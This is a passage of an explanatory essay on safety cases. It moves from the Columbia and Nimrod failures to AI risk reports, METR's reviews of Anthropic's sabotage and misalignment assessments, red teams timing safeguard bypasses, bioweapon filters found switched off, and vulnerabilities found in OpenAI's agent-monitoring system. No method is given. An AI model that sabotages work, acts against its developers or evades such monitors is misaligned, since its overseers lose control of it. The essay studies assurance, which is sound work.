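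The Columbia foam slide is better evidence than Challenger that wording matters, because the engineers had the crucial number and printed it. In a safety case, that number would be an undercutting defeater, because the tests may have been correct but were weak evidence about a piece of foam that size. A clearer heading would have been "We have no tests of foam this large".

It is hard to know whether a better slide would have changed the decision. The board was writing after the accident, and managers had seen earlier shuttles return safely after foam strikes. The board also found that the engineers needed pictures to assess the damage but had to show that there was a problem before they could get them. Even a perfect slide could only have shown managers that the engineers didn't know how bad the damage was, and managers would have had to treat that uncertainty as a reason to get the pictures.

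### Nimrod's "safe anyway" assumption

Having a formal safety case doesn't ensure that anyone has looked for hazards. In September 2006, the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The likely cause was fuel touching a hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case took almost four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to the official review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

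Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and missed the key dangers. The people who wrote it widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so their work became mostly paperwork. He concluded that with proper care they would have found the fire risk, and the loss of XV230 would have been avoided. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his explanation that the purpose of a safety case is to find and deal with potentially catastrophic hazards before they cause an accident.

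The "safe anyway" argument is weaker than it sounds. By the rule of three, 30 years without a fatal fire of this kind are compatible with a chance of up to 10 percent a year. Design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989 all contributed to the accident, according to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, a consultancy's summary of the review. The relevant record was therefore shorter than 30 years. When the team finished the safety case in 2005, the aircraft had flown with all three flaws for about 16 years, which is compatible with a chance of up to 19 percent a year. Earlier incidents should also have been a warning.

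Pharmacy managers could make the same mistake by concluding that the assistant is safe after six months without a complaint. Customers who take a wrong dose may never connect their illness with the assistant, so the lack of complaints would be even weaker evidence of safety than the Nimrod's record.

### Confirmation bias and the replies to it

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that what happened with the Nimrod could happen with any safety case. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, which they can nearly always find, and interpret doubtful evidence in its favour. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, as a red team does.

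If Leveson is right, a finished safety case is very weak evidence that a system is safe. Suppose 90 percent of systems are safe, and a motivated team can write a convincing case for 95 percent of the safe ones and 80 percent of the unsafe ones. Reading a convincing case should raise the probability that the system is safe only from 90 to 91 percent. If critical reviewers approved 95 percent of the safe systems but only 20 percent of the unsafe ones, their approval should raise it to almost 98 percent.

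Defenders of safety cases therefore usually propose ways to make them harder to pass. One is to have the case reviewed by people who don't need the product to ship. Another is to record the doubts people raised, including those the team rejected, so that reviewers can see more than the final argument. A third is to build the case around defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute call this "eliminative argumentation". Confidence in a claim grows as the team eliminates its defeaters, and the team might report in the case that it has eliminated 8 of 10.

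Such a count is easy to manipulate, because the team could reach 18 of 20 by adding ten doubts that it can answer immediately. Teams are also likely to think of doubts they already know how to answer. Red team findings help because they come from people who were trying to make the product fail. At the pharmacy, the testers should write the defeaters, and someone outside the product team should decide whether the team has answered them.

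### Whether safety cases work

Slides from MITRE (2025), a non-profit that does research for the US government, rank assurance cases as the strongest form of assurance, followed by tests and analysis, with unsupported assertion as the weakest. This ranking is not evidence about accidents.

NASA paid for two reports on assurance cases. In the first, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described twelve uses in different fields and reviewed methods for evaluating the cases. In 2017, the same researchers asked what it means for an assurance case to "work". They reviewed over 50 sources, interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners, and identified seven main claimed benefits, with the evidence for and against each. Because they relied on literature and interviews, they could judge whether the claims were plausible but not measure how much safer the systems became. In 2020, there was still little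 empirical evidence of what safety cases achieve.

*Software Assurance of Autonomous Spacecraft Control* offers limited evidence of how engineers react to assurance cases. It describes an attempt to introduce them to software engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The engineers understood the format and found it useful to break an argument into smaller pieces when discussing it. But they didn't adopt it for their formal reviews, which the researchers attribute to reluctance to abandon the laboratory's usual style.

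Experiments with reviewers would be cheaper than experiments with products. Researchers could plant an error in a safety case and give half the reviewers a version that also lists defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. If 40 percent of reviewers find the error in the ordinary version and 60 percent find it in the version with the list, about 100 reviewers in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The experiment would measure whether reviewers notice the error, but not whether anyone then repairs the product.

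### Safety cases for AI

The UK AI Security Institute has helped write several templates and examples for AI developers. One, from 2024, sets out how a developer could argue that a model isn't good enough at hacking to pose an unacceptable risk. The developer lists the ways the model could help attackers, chooses test tasks to represent each one, and connects the results to the main claim.

An example safety case from 2025 covers an AI model that could help with dangerous misuse but has safeguards. A red team measures how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, and a mathematical model uses this to estimate how far they would reduce the risk. The developer updates the estimate while people are using the product. Release depends on this estimate, so a finding that the safeguards take two hours to bypass instead of two weeks could defeat the case for release. These examples involve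 hypothetical developers, so they can't show what a real company would do with an awkward result.

Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing to safety cases for AI models in use. They argue from evidence that certain catastrophic risks are low, though they don't follow the formal structure of a safety case. Company staff explained in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, that they wrote the first one as practice for possible future obligations under the company's safety policy. That report covered models in use in the summer of 2025 and had an internal review and one by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models.

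METR has since reviewed other reports and sections. Its conclusions in four of the reviews follow a pattern:

| Date of METR's review | Anthropic's claim | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low | Agreed, with recommendations |
| March 2026 | The risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 is very low | Agreed, but disputed some of the supporting claims |
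| May 2026 | The risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research is very low | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate |
| November 2026 | Catastrophic risks from the models of July 2026 were low | Agreed, but thought the models might already have crossed a warning threshold |

METR accepted the main claim in each of these reviews. Anthropic may have been right each time, or a reviewer that depends on a company for access may hesitate to reject its conclusion. The serious criticism in the reviews counts against the second explanation. Reviewers assessed the conclusion separately from the argument for it, from the first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), to the one in March, in which METR (2026) disputed individual steps.

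The May review shows why that is useful. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model, and METR (2026) found that the report had counted a missing answer as a negative one. The sample was also small, and METR's own research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. METR agreed with the report's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. With only the report, it would probably have disagreed. Similarly, the pharmacy's assistant could be safe even though the case for it was bad.

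Anthropic was expected to revise the report, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) took the planned changes into account. METR also published its review of the original version, so readers can see the original criticism. This is good practice for red teams too, because if a finding is dropped from the final version of a report, readers can't tell whether anyone answered it.

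### The August report and a factor of two

Anthropic published its next report on August 14, 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz thought it revealed a lot of new information the company didn't have to disclose, some of it rather alarming. That is some evidence against Leveson's objection, because a team that looked only for reassuring evidence would have written a less alarming report.

One passage in the public version of Anthropic's report was more reassuring than the evidence behind it. It stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Using the private report, METR calculated a speed-up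 of 1.97 from one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Both phrases accurately describe 1.97, but a reader who sees "not yet by a factor of 2" could imagine 1.3, and would not learn that the company thought a factor above 2 was plausible. As with the Columbia slide, the analysts knew about the uncertainty, but the people who had only the summary did not. A report that compares an estimate with a threshold should give the estimate and its range, especially when the estimate is close to the threshold.

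The distinction mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a warning threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but said the company's models might plausibly have crossed the threshold by July 15. It concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

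On November 10, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The filing came five days after METR's review, but the timing doesn't show that the review caused it. Anthropic had much of the same evidence, and its own staff may have been moving towards the same conclusion.

METR's separate estimate of the acceleration is also less precise than the argument about wording suggests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put progress at about twice the earlier rate in October, but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times that rate. The estimate also covers a later period than the August report, so progress between July and October could explain some of the difference.

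### How independent the reviews are

Anthropic gave METR unusual access for the November work. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and saw internal data. But Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up.

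Readers therefore know that METR found the evidence persuasive but can't check most of it. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which is much better than silent redaction because readers can see which steps of the argument they have to take on trust.

The terms differ between reviews. For one of the August report's sections on misalignment (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions), the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A veto can still affect a review by making the writers more careful about what they include in the first draft.

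A reviewer who sees only the report can find gaps in the argument but not evidence the company omitted. The pharmacy could have the same problem if it hired an outside pharmacist to review its safety case but provided only the summary. The pharmacist should be able to read the three failed conversations and others they pick at random.

### Whether a finding changed a product

A more serious problem in the August report involved the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters didn't run on about 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and after disclosing it, retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, according to the blog post *Anthropic's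 August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

This is a real example of a finding defeating a claim. The filters couldn't protect conversations in which they weren't running, however good they were in tests. A team can easily leave the claim "the filter is on" out of a safety case because it seems too obvious to need evidence. The pharmacy's claim 3 has the same weakness, since the filter for dangerous drugs might work on the website but be missing from the mobile app.

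The gap ended in April, four months before the report came out, so publication can't have led to the repair. Work on an earlier report might have led to it, or an engineer might have found the problem while doing something else. The changed rating shows that the finding affected the safety case, but it doesn't show whether the safety case affected the product.

The August report also disclosed an internal model, called Model 2, that Anthropic had no plans to release. Withholding a model would be the clearest effect a safety case could have, but the decision alone isn't evidence of a safety finding, because companies also hold back models when they cost too much to run or a better one is nearly ready.

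An outside review at OpenAI comes closer to a fix. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks examining the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. The review wasn't a safety case, and no one required OpenAI to answer its findings as a condition of using the agents.

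Findings in these published cases and reviews changed a rating, a sentence in a report and perhaps a company's view of its own threshold. None of the documents describes a defeated claim that led to a change in the product and then to a retest showing that the failure had become rarer. The pharmacy could publish that sequence on one page, with the original claim of fewer than 156 unsafe answers a month, the 3 failures in 400 conversations, the change to the assistant, and the results of a few thousand new conversations.
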